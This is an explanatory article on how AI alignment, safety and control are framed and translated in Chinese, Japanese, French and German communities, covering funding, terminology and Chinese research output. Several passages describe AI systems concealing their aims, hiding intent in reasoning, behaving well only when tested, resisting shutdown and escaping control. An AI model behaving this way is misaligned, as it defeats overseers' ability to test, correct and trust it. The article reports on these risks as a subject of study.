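# AI alignment in China, Japan, France, Germany and other non-English research communities

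## What is compared, and the English-language debate it is measured against

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what accords with human values. Researchers in the United States and Britain named the problem and wrote most of the early literature on it, in English. People who work in Chinese, Japanese, French, German, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Portuguese have since encountered the idea, sometimes in translation and often in the original. Some adopted it, some changed it, and some decided that an older tradition of their own dealt with the same questions better. Judging how far any of them departed from the English-language debate requires knowing that debate, which contains more disagreement than outsiders tend to expect.

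If a video site trains its recommendation system to maximise clicks, and divisive or sensational videos draw the most clicks, the system will learn to promote them. It does what its training rewarded, but users come away angrier or unable to stop watching. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) uses such recommenders as an example of a system that can meet its designers' wishes and still conflict with wider social values.

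Value alignment is the part of the alignment problem that concerns human values, and it raises the question of whose values count. A translation app hardly raises that question. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a safety researcher's blog post, points out that people expect such an app only to translate when asked. An AI agent that acts on its own initiative is a harder case, because it has to work out what its owner would approve of without asking.

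AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, including unintended harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simplest form of that definition, which counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, and finds it in tension with how people in the field talk. Many English-speaking researchers use "AI safety" for work on very capable future systems and "AI ethics" for work on fairness, privacy, dignity and responsibility, mostly in systems already in use. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is a safety term. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability, and separately from malicious use.

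### From Wiener to the extinction statements

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, stated the core worry decades before anyone called it alignment. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) was thinking of checkers programs that could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. He argued that a machine pursues the goal people gave it, which may differ from the one they intended, and that it may act so fast that they find out too late. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who build such machines need to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

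Alignment researchers now often treat Wiener as a forerunner, though they seem to have made part of that connection in retrospect. The post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the later debate took place, presents the paper's overlap with the forum's themes as a striking find.

The modern debate began with a small group of writers in the 2000s. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates its start to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He at first used the term "Friendly AI". To settle which values a powerful system should have, he proposed that it carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes would then converge. He left open how much agreement this requires.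 His readers on LessWrong called themselves rationalists, and they overlapped with the effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, turned these ideas into the book that reached everyone else, *Superintelligence* (2014). Its argument runs roughly as follows:

- Any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a cleverer machine need not be a kinder one.
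- Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and to avoid shutdown, since a system that someone has switched off achieves nothing.
- A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore resist the people trying to correct it.

Bostrom's example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Capping the goal at one million paperclips does not obviously help, because the machine can never be certain of its count and so has a reason to keep checking. This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that advanced AI will act to maximise some quantity. Burden et al. observe that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way, and they leave open whether machines must.

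The word "alignment" came into use in the same year. A forum post, *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*, traces it to the phrase "value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Yudkowsky's institute also used "aligning" in the title of a 2014 paper. When a contributor to the thread *When was the term "AI alignment" coined?* asked Russell, he said he had not coined the name, so its origin remains uncertain.

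Russell's meaning is clearer. In an essay for Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, he proposed that machines learn human values by watching what people do. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee in the morning infers that coffee is desirable, and a robot with an English owner learns the same about tea. Russell conceded that values show "regional variations", and his slides for the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, list differences between cultures among the "obvious difficulties". The English-language founders thus treated cultural difference as a measurement problem for a learning algorithm to handle, and few of them asked whether another culture might frame the whole problem differently. Russell later preferred the word "preferences" to "values". He explains in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that he had meant "value" in the economist's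 sense, a measure of how desirable anything is, pizza included, and not in the everyday sense, in which values help people settle moral dilemmas.

The word "alignment" then acquired an engineering use. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could translate "apple" into French if a user typed a list of translated fruit for it to continue, but it did not reliably follow a plain instruction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did much to fix that. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. OpenAI's researchers described models without this training as "not aligned with their users". *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post built on a table of 323 dated events, counts 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. By then the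 method was standard practice, and many of the people using it had no particular interest in superintelligence.

Two public statements in 2023 had the opposite effect. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined several hundred others in signing a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Many officials and journalists outside the English-speaking world probably first heard of alignment in connection with human extinction.

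### Who paid for it

The American foundation Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest funder for most of this history. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts its spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015 and $81.7 million in 2021. Spending jumped to $43.2 million in 2017, mostly because of a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. Russell's centre at Berkeley received $5.6 million. In 2022 the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX added at least $18.7 million in half a year before the exchange collapsed.

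The donors funded a community as well as research. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions drew students in and spread shared moral convictions through companies, universities and policy organisations.

The genealogy's claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is doubtful. The post itemises about $335 million from all sources from 2024 to mid-2026, but Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) credits Coefficient Giving alone with $409 million in 2025 and projects about $1 billion from it in 2026. Governments and companies have also begun funding the field. OpenAI, for instance, gave $7.5 million to an alignment fund that the British government's AI Security Institute created.

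Some of this money now goes to non-English research communities. Manifund lists the Astralis Foundation, a British and Swedish charity that funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, including China, and that planned to reach around $100 million in 2026. An alignment group that depends on foreign grants is weaker evidence of local demand than one backed by a domestic university or ministry.

### Three ideals under one word

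English speakers themselves complain about the word "alignment". The forum essay *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* separates "aimability", making a system do what its owner intends, whether good or bad, from "goalcraft", choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals according to what has to be aligned and with what.

| Ideal | What has to be aligned | With what | Example of failure |
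|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | The system's measurable behaviour | The intentions of its developers or users | A chatbot invents a source |
| Social judiciousness | The system as people use it in society | A moral or social standard outside the company | A recommender deepens polarisation |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of a future, very capable system | Goals that leave people in charge | A system conceals its aims until nobody can stop it |

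Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals sometimes compete. A model that invents fewer facts is more reliable and spreads less misinformation. But a researcher who fears an AI takeover may object, because a more accurate model may also understand its own situation better and so be more able to deceive its testers. Similarly, if a company trains a model until its written reasoning never looks objectionable, the visible text improves, but the model may have learned to hide its intent.

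Filtering training data may serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of task reliability. Jha and colleagues accept this example but reject the broader claim that conflicts between the ideals are rare and that most safety work serves everyone. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which mentions "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing the ideals. An auditor working from that phrase could test for demographic bias when the worry was a model copying itself, or the reverse. Their argument shows that the ideals can conflict, but they do not measure how often this happens and list it as a question for future research.

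The scheme is still a useful yardstick, since one can ask which of the three ideals any research community adopted when it took up "alignment". Jha and colleagues define a takeover failure as a system that "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world", which read literally also covers a recommender that maximises clicks. The ideal is more useful if reserved for systems that escape human control. They also argue that since almost nobody wants an AI takeover, researchers who pass over this ideal must find the scenario implausible. This doesn't quite follow, because a researcher can think a takeover possible and still judge that discrimination in today's welfare systems should take priority when budgets are limited.

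The list is also incomplete, as its makers say. One idea they mention that does not fit easily is "bidirectional" alignment, in which people and AI systems adapt to each other. So a community that answers "none of these" may still have understood the question.

The English-language baseline has local assumptions. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that much alignment thinking, especially among the rationalists, assumes that reasonable people would converge on the same values if they thought long enough. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that the field is "erasing human inputs", with some studies setting their criteria without consulting anyone. Critics writing in English have already made several of the objections one might expect from abroad.

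### Comparing like with like

The English-language literature is itself divided between safety and ethics, and this division can be mistaken for a difference between countries. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations between authors stayed within one camp. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reclassified 4,317 of those papers under narrower definitions. Of the papers Roytburg and Miller had labelled ethics, 81.1 per cent kept the label, but only 27.3 per cent of those they had labelled safety did. Most of the rest of the safety papers concerned reliability or machine learning in general, so part of the measured gap is probably between ethicists and ordinary engineers. The two camps still exist, however. A French ethicist and a Californian safety researcher will disagree about priorities, but a Californian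 ethicist would disagree with that researcher in much the same way. A fair comparison between countries therefore matches ethicists with ethicists and officials with officials. It also covers how large each group is, who funds it and whether its government listens to it.

Sorting people by language has its own limits. French is spoken in Montréal as well as Paris, and German in Vienna and Zürich as well as Berlin. Researchers almost everywhere publish technical papers in English. Jha and colleagues, who work partly in Sweden and Prague, wrote in English for a conference in Seoul. One can therefore learn little about a community from the language of its papers. Where the researchers work is better evidence, as is what people write for readers at home in textbooks, newspapers, parliamentary reports and laws.

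Researchers, campaigners and officials also need separate treatment within each country, because they often disagree and write under different pressures. A researcher has to satisfy reviewers. A campaigner wants to move the public, and may state a risk more starkly than the evidence allows. An official's text usually needs approval from several ministries with different interests, so its vagueness may be deliberate. The report by Bengio and colleagues shows how easily these groups can be confused. Its advisory panel includes nominees from China, France, Germany and Japan, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing is among the senior advisers, but the report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any adviser or of any government that supported it. Yao's listing is evidence that a leading Chinese computer scientist takes part in this discussion, but the Chinese government's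 position has to be established from its own publications.

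## How the key terms were translated

The English words "alignment", "safety", "security" and "control" cause most of the difficulty in translating the AI debate, including government publications. "Alignment" was a new technical term, so people writing in other languages had to find or borrow a word for it. The other three already had equivalents in law, engineering and policing, and those older uses still affect how readers understand them.

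| English | Chinese | Japanese | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alignment | 对齐 (duìqí), "line up evenly" | アライメント (araimento), the English word in Japanese script | alignement | Ausrichtung, "orientation"; or Alignment |
| safety | 安全 (ānquán) | 安全 (anzen), 安全性 (anzensei); セーフティ (sēfuti) | sécurité, sometimes sûreté | Sicherheit |
| security | 安全 (ānquán) | セキュリティ (sekyuriti); 安全保障 (anzen hoshō) for national security | sûreté, often sécurité | Sicherheit |
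| control | 控制 (kòngzhì) | 制御 (seigyo) | contrôle, maîtrise | Kontrolle, Steuerung |
| loss of control | 失控 (shīkòng) | 制御不能 (seigyo funō), "impossible to control" | perte de contrôle | Kontrollverlust |

### Alignment

The Chinese term for alignment, 对齐, joins a character for facing or matching with one for even or level. It is used for soldiers straightening a rank and for aligning text to the left or right in a word processor. Staff at Chinese internet companies also use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan, which other people mock as office jargon. The word therefore sounds ordinary and rather mechanical to a Chinese reader, who can easily picture misalignment as a crooked line.

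*对齐的理论、技术与评估 (Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)*, a survey for Chinese-speaking researchers (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), gives 对齐 the same definition that "alignment" standardly has in English. It translates "misalignment" as 对齐失败, "alignment failure".

"Value alignment" becomes 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí). 价值 means worth in general, and economists use it for the value of goods, so the term has the same ambiguity between economic and moral value as Russell's "value". Chinese has a longer word for the values a person holds, 价值观 (jiàzhíguān, literally "view of value"), which Ji and colleagues use in their definition. The longer word also has a political association, because Chinese readers constantly see it in the Communist Party's phrase "socialist core values".

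Japanese writers mostly transliterate "alignment" as アライメント. Drivers know this loanword from wheel alignment, but they cannot tell from it what an AI system should be aligned with. Several native words could replace it, but each would shift the meaning. 整合 (seigō) means consistency, as when two sets of accounts agree. 調整 (chōsei) means adjustment, which includes both tuning an instrument and working out a compromise between departments. 一致 (itchi) means agreement, but not the process of reaching it. Writers who want to be understood often follow the loanword with an explanation that uses 整合 or 一致.

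"Alignment" was easiest to translate into French, since "alignement" already existed and English had borrowed its own word from French. The Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF), Quebec's language authority, records older technical uses, including one for the position of text on a page. Another OQLF entry, *alignement*, describes how a fitter brings a motor's axis parallel to a pump's, which serves as the reference, and then makes the two coincide. This use suits the AI sense well, because one side stays fixed and the other has to move. But in French politics, a country that "s'aligne sur" another follows its line, so some readers may also take the word to imply obedience.

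The European Union's AI Act has official French and German wording for "alignment", and all its language versions have equal legal force. In the European Commission's English text, Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, refers to unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The Council of the EU's French text has "l'alignement sur l'intention humaine", and its German text has "Ausrichtung auf menschliche Absicht".

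"Ausrichtung" is correct German, but it suggests a direction rather than an exact match. Germans use it for the way an antenna points, a party's political leaning or a company's strategy, and also for hosting an event. Many German computer scientists therefore write "Alignment" or "KI-Alignment" ("KI" is the German abbreviation for AI), which colleagues recognise at once but a newspaper reader may not.

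France has an official body, the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française, that proposes French replacements for foreign terms. The government publishes them in its official gazette, and civil servants then have to use them. *50 termes clés de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), published by the commission, gives "dialogueur" for chatbot and "instruction générative" for prompt, and advises against "modèle de fondation" for foundation model. More than half of its terms date from the 2020s, but it has no entry for alignment or AI safety. The commission's full database holds over 9,500 terms, so alignment's absence from this selection shows only that it was not counted among the key AI terms in the year France hosted an AI summit. The commission may also have seen little need for a replacement, since it exists mainly to keep English words out and "alignement" already looks French.

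### Safety and security

English speakers use "safety" mainly for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from attackers. The Chinese word 安全 and the German word "Sicherheit" can each cover both. The characters of 安全 mean roughly "at peace" and "whole", and together they mean freedom from danger. "Sicherheit" can also mean certainty. For example, the German version of the AI Act aims to give innovators "Rechtssicherheit", or legal certainty.

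Speakers of both languages can draw the distinction by adding another word. German engineers use "funktionale Sicherheit" for preventing dangerous machine failures and "Informationssicherheit" for preventing data theft. But an added word does not always make the meaning clear. In the German version of the AI Act, the recital on protecting models from theft calls for "Betriebssicherheitsmaßnahmen", a literal rendering of "operational security measures". "Betriebssicherheit" is also the name of a branch of German workplace law that covers equipment such as lifts and pressure vessels, so a German safety officer could easily misread the sentence.

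The Chinese term 安全 has been translated as both "security" and "safety" in the title of the same draft standard. In October 2023 TC260, the government's standards committee for information security, released draft rules for public services based on generative AI, with an English title that began "Basic security requirements". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, published the draft as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). CSET's translator's note explains that 安全 can mean either word. CSET chose "safety" in most places because it judged that the draft was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

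Translating the term as "safety" is defensible, but it is an interpretation, and the standard's committee had chosen "security". That may simply have been habit, since the committee's name included "information security". Neither English word fits very well, because much of the standard concerns what a chatbot may say, including about politics.

The difficulty is clearer in CSET's translation of a later version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). The Chinese title contains 安全 twice, translated first as part of "Cybersecurity Technology" and then as "Safety". A chapter called "Training Data Security Requirements" has sections on "Data Source Safety", "Data Content Security" and "Data Annotation Safety". The overview refers to a part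 on "model security", but that chapter is headed "Model Safety Requirements". Counts of "safety" and "security" in a translated Chinese document therefore partly reflect the translator's choices. It is better to look at which dangers the text lists. Under this draft, for example, providers are to watch for data theft and hidden backdoors and assess whether their supply of chips is stable, which are security matters however 安全 is translated.

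French has two words, "sécurité" and "sûreté", and this has made translation harder because different professions use them differently. Both come from the Latin *securitas*. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris organisation that calls itself the French Center for AI Safety in English, explains in a footnote to its founding announcement that "safety" usually becomes "sécurité" and "security" becomes "sûreté". French aviation follows this pairing, using "sécurité aérienne" for protection against crashes and "sûreté" for protection against hijackers.

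Nuclear engineers use the two words in nearly the opposite way. For them, "sûreté nucléaire" means the technical and organisational measures that prevent accidents or limit their effects. "Sécurité nucléaire" is broader in French law and includes protection against malicious acts. A French nuclear engineer will therefore take "sûreté de l'IA" to mean preventing accidents, while an airport engineer will take it to mean keeping attackers out.

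AI policy has no settled French translation for "safety" and "security". The French version of the EU AI Act uses "sécurité" both where the English has public health and safety and where it has economic security. A French library catalogue describes the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as dealing with "la sûreté et la sécurité". If the cataloguer kept the English order, "sûreté" here translates "safety", the reverse of CeSIA's rule, which CeSIA qualifies with "usually".

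Japanese distinguishes safety from security most easily, because it borrowed the English word "security" as セキュリティ, which it uses for computer security. 安全, written with the same characters as in Chinese, covers safety at work or on the road. National security is 安全保障, literally "a guarantee of safety".

### Control

The English word "control" can mean an inspector's check on a machine, but it more often means a person's power over it. The checking sense is much stronger in the French "contrôle". A "contrôle technique" is the periodic roadworthiness test for cars, and a "contrôleur" on a train checks tickets. French speakers often use "maîtrise" for mastery of something.

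In the AI Act, for example, the French text uses "contrôle" where the English and German texts use two different words. "Regulatory oversight" of AI is "contrôle réglementaire" in French and "Regulierungsaufsicht" in German, while human oversight is "contrôle humain" and "menschliche Aufsicht". The English text's "issues of control" are also problems of "contrôle" in French, but "Kontrollprobleme" in German. A French reader therefore finds the same word for a regulator's inspection, a human supervisor's duty and the danger that a model escapes its makers' control. That reader might naturally, though not inevitably, think of loss of control as a failure of supervision that more inspection would fix.

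German separates the senses of "control" further. In the same recital, the German text uses "steuern" (to steer) where the English mentions a model's capacity to "control physical systems". "Steuern" describes an engineer operating a machine, while "kontrollieren" and "Aufsicht" (supervision) describe an authority overseeing it. "Kontrollverlust" (loss of control) is also an everyday word, used of drunk people or governments in a crisis, and does not sound like science fiction.

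The Chinese 失控 is just as ordinary, used for a car skidding on ice or a person losing their temper. Its positive counterpart, 可控 (kěkòng, "controllable"), has two uses that are easy to confuse. Ji and colleagues list controllability (可控性) as one of four goals of alignment, alongside robustness, interpretability and ethical behaviour. In Chinese industrial policy, however, 自主可控 describes technology that China can develop and maintain without depending on foreign suppliers. A translator therefore has to work out whether a "controllable" model is one that obeys its operators or one that runs on domestic chips.

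The Japanese word for "control" in the engineering sense is 制御 (seigyo), which engineers use for thermostats and robot arms. Writers use 支配 (shihai) for domination and 管理 (kanri) for administration. A sentence that uses 制御 for controlling AI therefore sounds technical and implies little about who should rule whom.

### "AI safety institute" in four languages

Several governments have created or named bodies in response to the British AI Safety Institute of 2023, and the names combine these translation choices. Germany's example is a research institute of the national aerospace centre, DLR. It predates the British institute and does not test frontier models for the state, but its name illustrates the German translation problem.

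| Country | Name at home | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| China | 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 | China AI Development and Safety/Security Research Network |
| Japan | AIセーフティ・インスティテュート | "AI Safety Institute", in Japanese script |
| France | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle | National Institute for the Evaluation and Safety/Security of AI |
| Germany (DLR) | Institut für KI-Sicherheit | Institute for AI Safety/Security |

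Japan transliterated the whole English name of its AI Safety Institute, although Japanese has its own words for "safety" (安全) and "institute". The name is easy to match with those of its counterparts abroad but sounds foreign in Japanese. DLR, the German Aerospace Center, instead used the German word *Sicherheit*, which covers both safety and security, and calls its institute the "Institute for AI Safety and Security" in English.

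The Chinese body's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety" (安全). That order is common in Chinese official language, while the English name puts safety first, the word that foreign safety researchers look for. Someone apparently considered both audiences, though the order of two nouns is limited evidence.

CeSIA had already described France's planned AI body as a national AI evaluation laboratory and the closest French equivalent to the safety institutes. The body's name therefore puts evaluation before safety. French agencies already test many other products, and the word "sécurité" covers both accidents and attacks.

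### Three books and their titles

Publishers, who also have to think about sales, have handled the title of Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in different ways. The Chinese edition, 超级智能, has a similar subtitle that lists a roadmap, dangers and coping strategies. The Japanese subtitle is "transcendent AI and the fate of humanity". The German edition is *Superintelligenz: Szenarien einer kommenden Revolution* ("scenarios of a coming revolution"), which leaves out the dangers. The French publisher kept the one-word title.

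The title of Russell's *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* changed more. The Japanese and Chinese editions both have the main title AI新生, which suggests a new birth or new life for AI. The Japanese subtitle refers to building "human-compatible intelligence", using a word for compatible, 互換 (gokan), that is familiar from computer parts. The Chinese subtitle refers to cracking the code of "human-machine coexistence" (人机共存). Both titles drop the word "control". The German edition uses the English main title, and its subtitle is about how people can keep control ("Kontrolle") of superintelligent machines.

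The argument is the same in each edition, and the titles are better evidence of what editors expected to sell than of whether East Asian readers want to live with AI or German readers want to command it. The Chinese example is still a useful caution against treating coexistence with machines as a specifically Japanese theme, as foreign commentators tend to do.

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a journalist's history of the field, is titled 人机对齐 ("human-machine alignment") in Chinese. The Chinese subtitle explains that AI is to learn human values, but the main title alone could also mean that people and machines adjust to each other.

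### Whether the words matter

Conjecture, a London AI safety company, helped to organise a 2023 conference in Tokyo. Its *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* reports much discussion of how poorly "alignment" translates into Japanese. Participants thought that this made a "misaligned" system harder to imagine and might slow the growth of a Japanese alignment community. The difficulty of imagining a misaligned system is plausible, because English speakers can form "misaligned" with a prefix, whereas Japanese speakers have to say something like "alignment has not been achieved", using an already opaque loanword.

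The second half is harder to support. Conjecture lists other obstacles too, including fast technical English and different assumptions about machines, so nobody can isolate the effect of the word. Chinese researchers also lack a neat equivalent of "misaligned" and manage with "alignment failure". French fits the theory even less well. If a good translation were enough to start a field, France should have been early, because French had an almost perfect word from the start. But CeSIA was founded only in March 2024, although its members had run training courses before that, and its founders put "sécurité" rather than "alignement" in its name.

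The usual reply is that researchers work in English anyway, so specialists who read English papers all day do not need a perfect Japanese or German term. Ji and colleagues inadvertently support this by printing the English word after each of their four goals and by using an acronym for them, RICE, that works only in English.

In Université Laval's *Nommer l'IA en français pour mieux la comprendre, l'encadrer et innover* (2026), Jean-François Lalonde, a computer scientist who worked on Quebec's official AI vocabulary, argues that naming concepts in French lets people question them, pass laws about them and innovate from their own culture. The vocabulary, which the Office québécois de la langue française updated in May 2026, covers more than 200 concepts. It translates "jailbreaking", the practice of getting round a model's safeguards, as "débridage". French speakers already use that word for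 removing the speed limiter from a moped, so people who have never heard of jailbreaking can guess what it means.

The habit of using English terms may partly result from a lack of equivalents in other languages. DataFranca's *Guide du vocabulaire essentiel de la science des données* (2025) observes that Quebec's companies and public agencies generally use English terms, and attributes this to the lack of a French lexicon. DataFranca, a Quebec group that promotes French terms in data science, publishes such lexicons, so it has an interest in this explanation. Still, the explanation shows why widespread use of English does not prove that translation makes no difference.

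Britain's case shows that a change in priorities can replace "safety" with "security" without any translation. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, interprets this as a narrowing towards harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with bias and freedom of speech explicitly out of scope. The group compares this to ignoring an aircraft's condition and worrying only about who the pilot is. It also says that English is one of the few languages to separate safety from security, which is too simple given how French and Japanese speakers use their own terms. If anything, the English distinction strengthens the example, because British ministers had two distinct words and deliberately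 exchanged one for the other.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but Chinese and German each use one word for both "safety" and "security" (*anquan* and *Sicherheit*). Translated literally, the new name is identical to the old one, so a journalist in Beijing or Berlin has to quote the English to explain the change. Readers there may have missed less than it seems. Under its new name, the institute set up the alignment fund to which OpenAI contributed, and alignment research is not limited to harms that someone causes deliberately. The Center for AI Policy acknowledged that a new name does not necessarily mean a change in the work.

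## Chinese researchers: how an imported idea became a technical field

Some Chinese scientists were thinking about superhuman machines well before China had an alignment field. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published an article about a "superbrain" that would match or surpass the human brain and keep improving itself. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but conceded that nobody yet knew whether it would be an angel or a devil. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay that draws mostly on Chinese-language speeches and papers, traces Huang's thinking from that article to a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

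Huang and six co-authors traced the risks of AGI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that people cannot control. The list resembles an earlier Western one, and according to the essay, the proposed remedies are muddled. For example, Huang's team recommends evolving human values inside a simulation, then calls this extremely difficult and suggests copying a whole human brain instead.

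Alignment, under that name, first reached China through books from abroad. Translations of Bostrom, Russell and Christian introduced general readers to the argument for it, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety research, added lectures and translations for students who might work on it. These books and lectures could create interest, but they gave engineers few concrete problems to work on.

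Alignment techniques spread among engineers in China, as they had elsewhere, because they were useful for developing large language models. A company that releases a chatbot has to make it follow instructions and refuse some requests, and in China it also has to keep the chatbot within the state's content rules. Training on human feedback helps with all of this. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports a noticeable rise in Chinese safety research by 2023, some of it explicitly about catastrophic risks.

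### The Peking University survey

Ji and colleagues at Peking University wrote an introductory survey of the field. They released a long English version in October 2023 and a 21-page Chinese version for beginners in July 2024, at a national conference on computational linguistics in Taiyuan. They also run a website with tutorials and collections of papers.

The four goals behind the survey's acronym, RICE, mean the following:

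- Robustness: the system behaves as intended in unfamiliar conditions and when someone attacks it.
- Interpretability: people can understand how it reaches its decisions.
- Controllability: people can direct it, and can step in to correct or stop it.
- Ethicality: it keeps to the moral standards of the society that uses it.

Ji and colleagues then divide the research into two halves. Forward alignment is training, such as learning from human feedback, that is meant to make a system meet the four goals. Backward alignment begins once the system exists. Researchers test whether the training worked and look inside the model for problems, while companies and governments decide what it may be used for. Their findings change the requirements for the next round of training, so the two halves form a loop.

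The four goals cover all three of the ideals that Jha and colleagues separate. Robustness is mostly about task reliability, ethicality about social judiciousness, and controllability about keeping people in charge. The survey doesn't choose among them, so it gives a good overview but little help in setting priorities. It also leaves open whose moral standards count. But it keeps the original worry intact for Chinese readers. The third sentence of the Chinese abstract cites the 2023 statement on extinction, so a student who came to Taiyuan for computational linguistics would have read about the risk of human extinction almost at once.

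### Counting the papers

Concordia AI has tried to measure the field since 2023. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counts only frontier-model papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, which excludes much safety research on smaller models. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the main figures from the report's July 2026 edition.

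| Period | Frontier safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months to about October 2023 | 6 (average) |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 (average) |
| June 2025 | about 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The count for April 2026 is almost four times the 2024 average. The comparison is rough, because the later figures are for single months and researchers tend to finish papers around conference deadlines. But the June 2025 count was already more than double that average, so one busy month cannot explain the whole increase. The figures do not show whether safety has become a larger share of Chinese AI research, which has also grown quickly.

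Concordia also counts "key research groups". In 2024 a group qualified if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three frontier safety papers, and 11 did. The 2026 edition lists 28, 20 of them at universities. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. If Concordia kept the same threshold, the field has spread well beyond its first few professors.

Much of the research resembles work done in California. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on hidden backdoors in AI agents, and on "weak-to-strong correction" by Yang Yaodong, who co-wrote the Peking University survey. Researchers at Tianjin University built a test for power-seeking and self-awareness. Interpretability research was scarce in 2024, but by 2026 Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* listed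 new papers on it, alongside work on agent security.

A few projects are more specific to China. FLAMES, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests models for both harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. Its criteria are one practical way to define the open-ended term "ethicality".

Concordia's method may make the two research communities look more alike than they are. Concordia adapted its categories from Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher, so papers based on a different idea of safety would be harder to classify.

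### What senior scientists argue

Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist who advises the International AI Safety Report, has given some of the starkest warnings. He told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues, who quote the speech, note that Yao expected destruction either from the nature of the machines or from malicious people. Yao is hard to dismiss in China as a crank or a mouthpiece for foreigners because he won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping.

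Yao is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* counts five meetings since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, participants warned that advanced systems may deceive people and escape their control. Deception matters so much to them because a good test result no longer shows that a model is safe if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves well for that reason.

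Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 extinction statement and warned the UN Security Council about the same danger. He told the council that people have not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. He also works on the problem within China, where he sits on a national AI governance committee and directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models.

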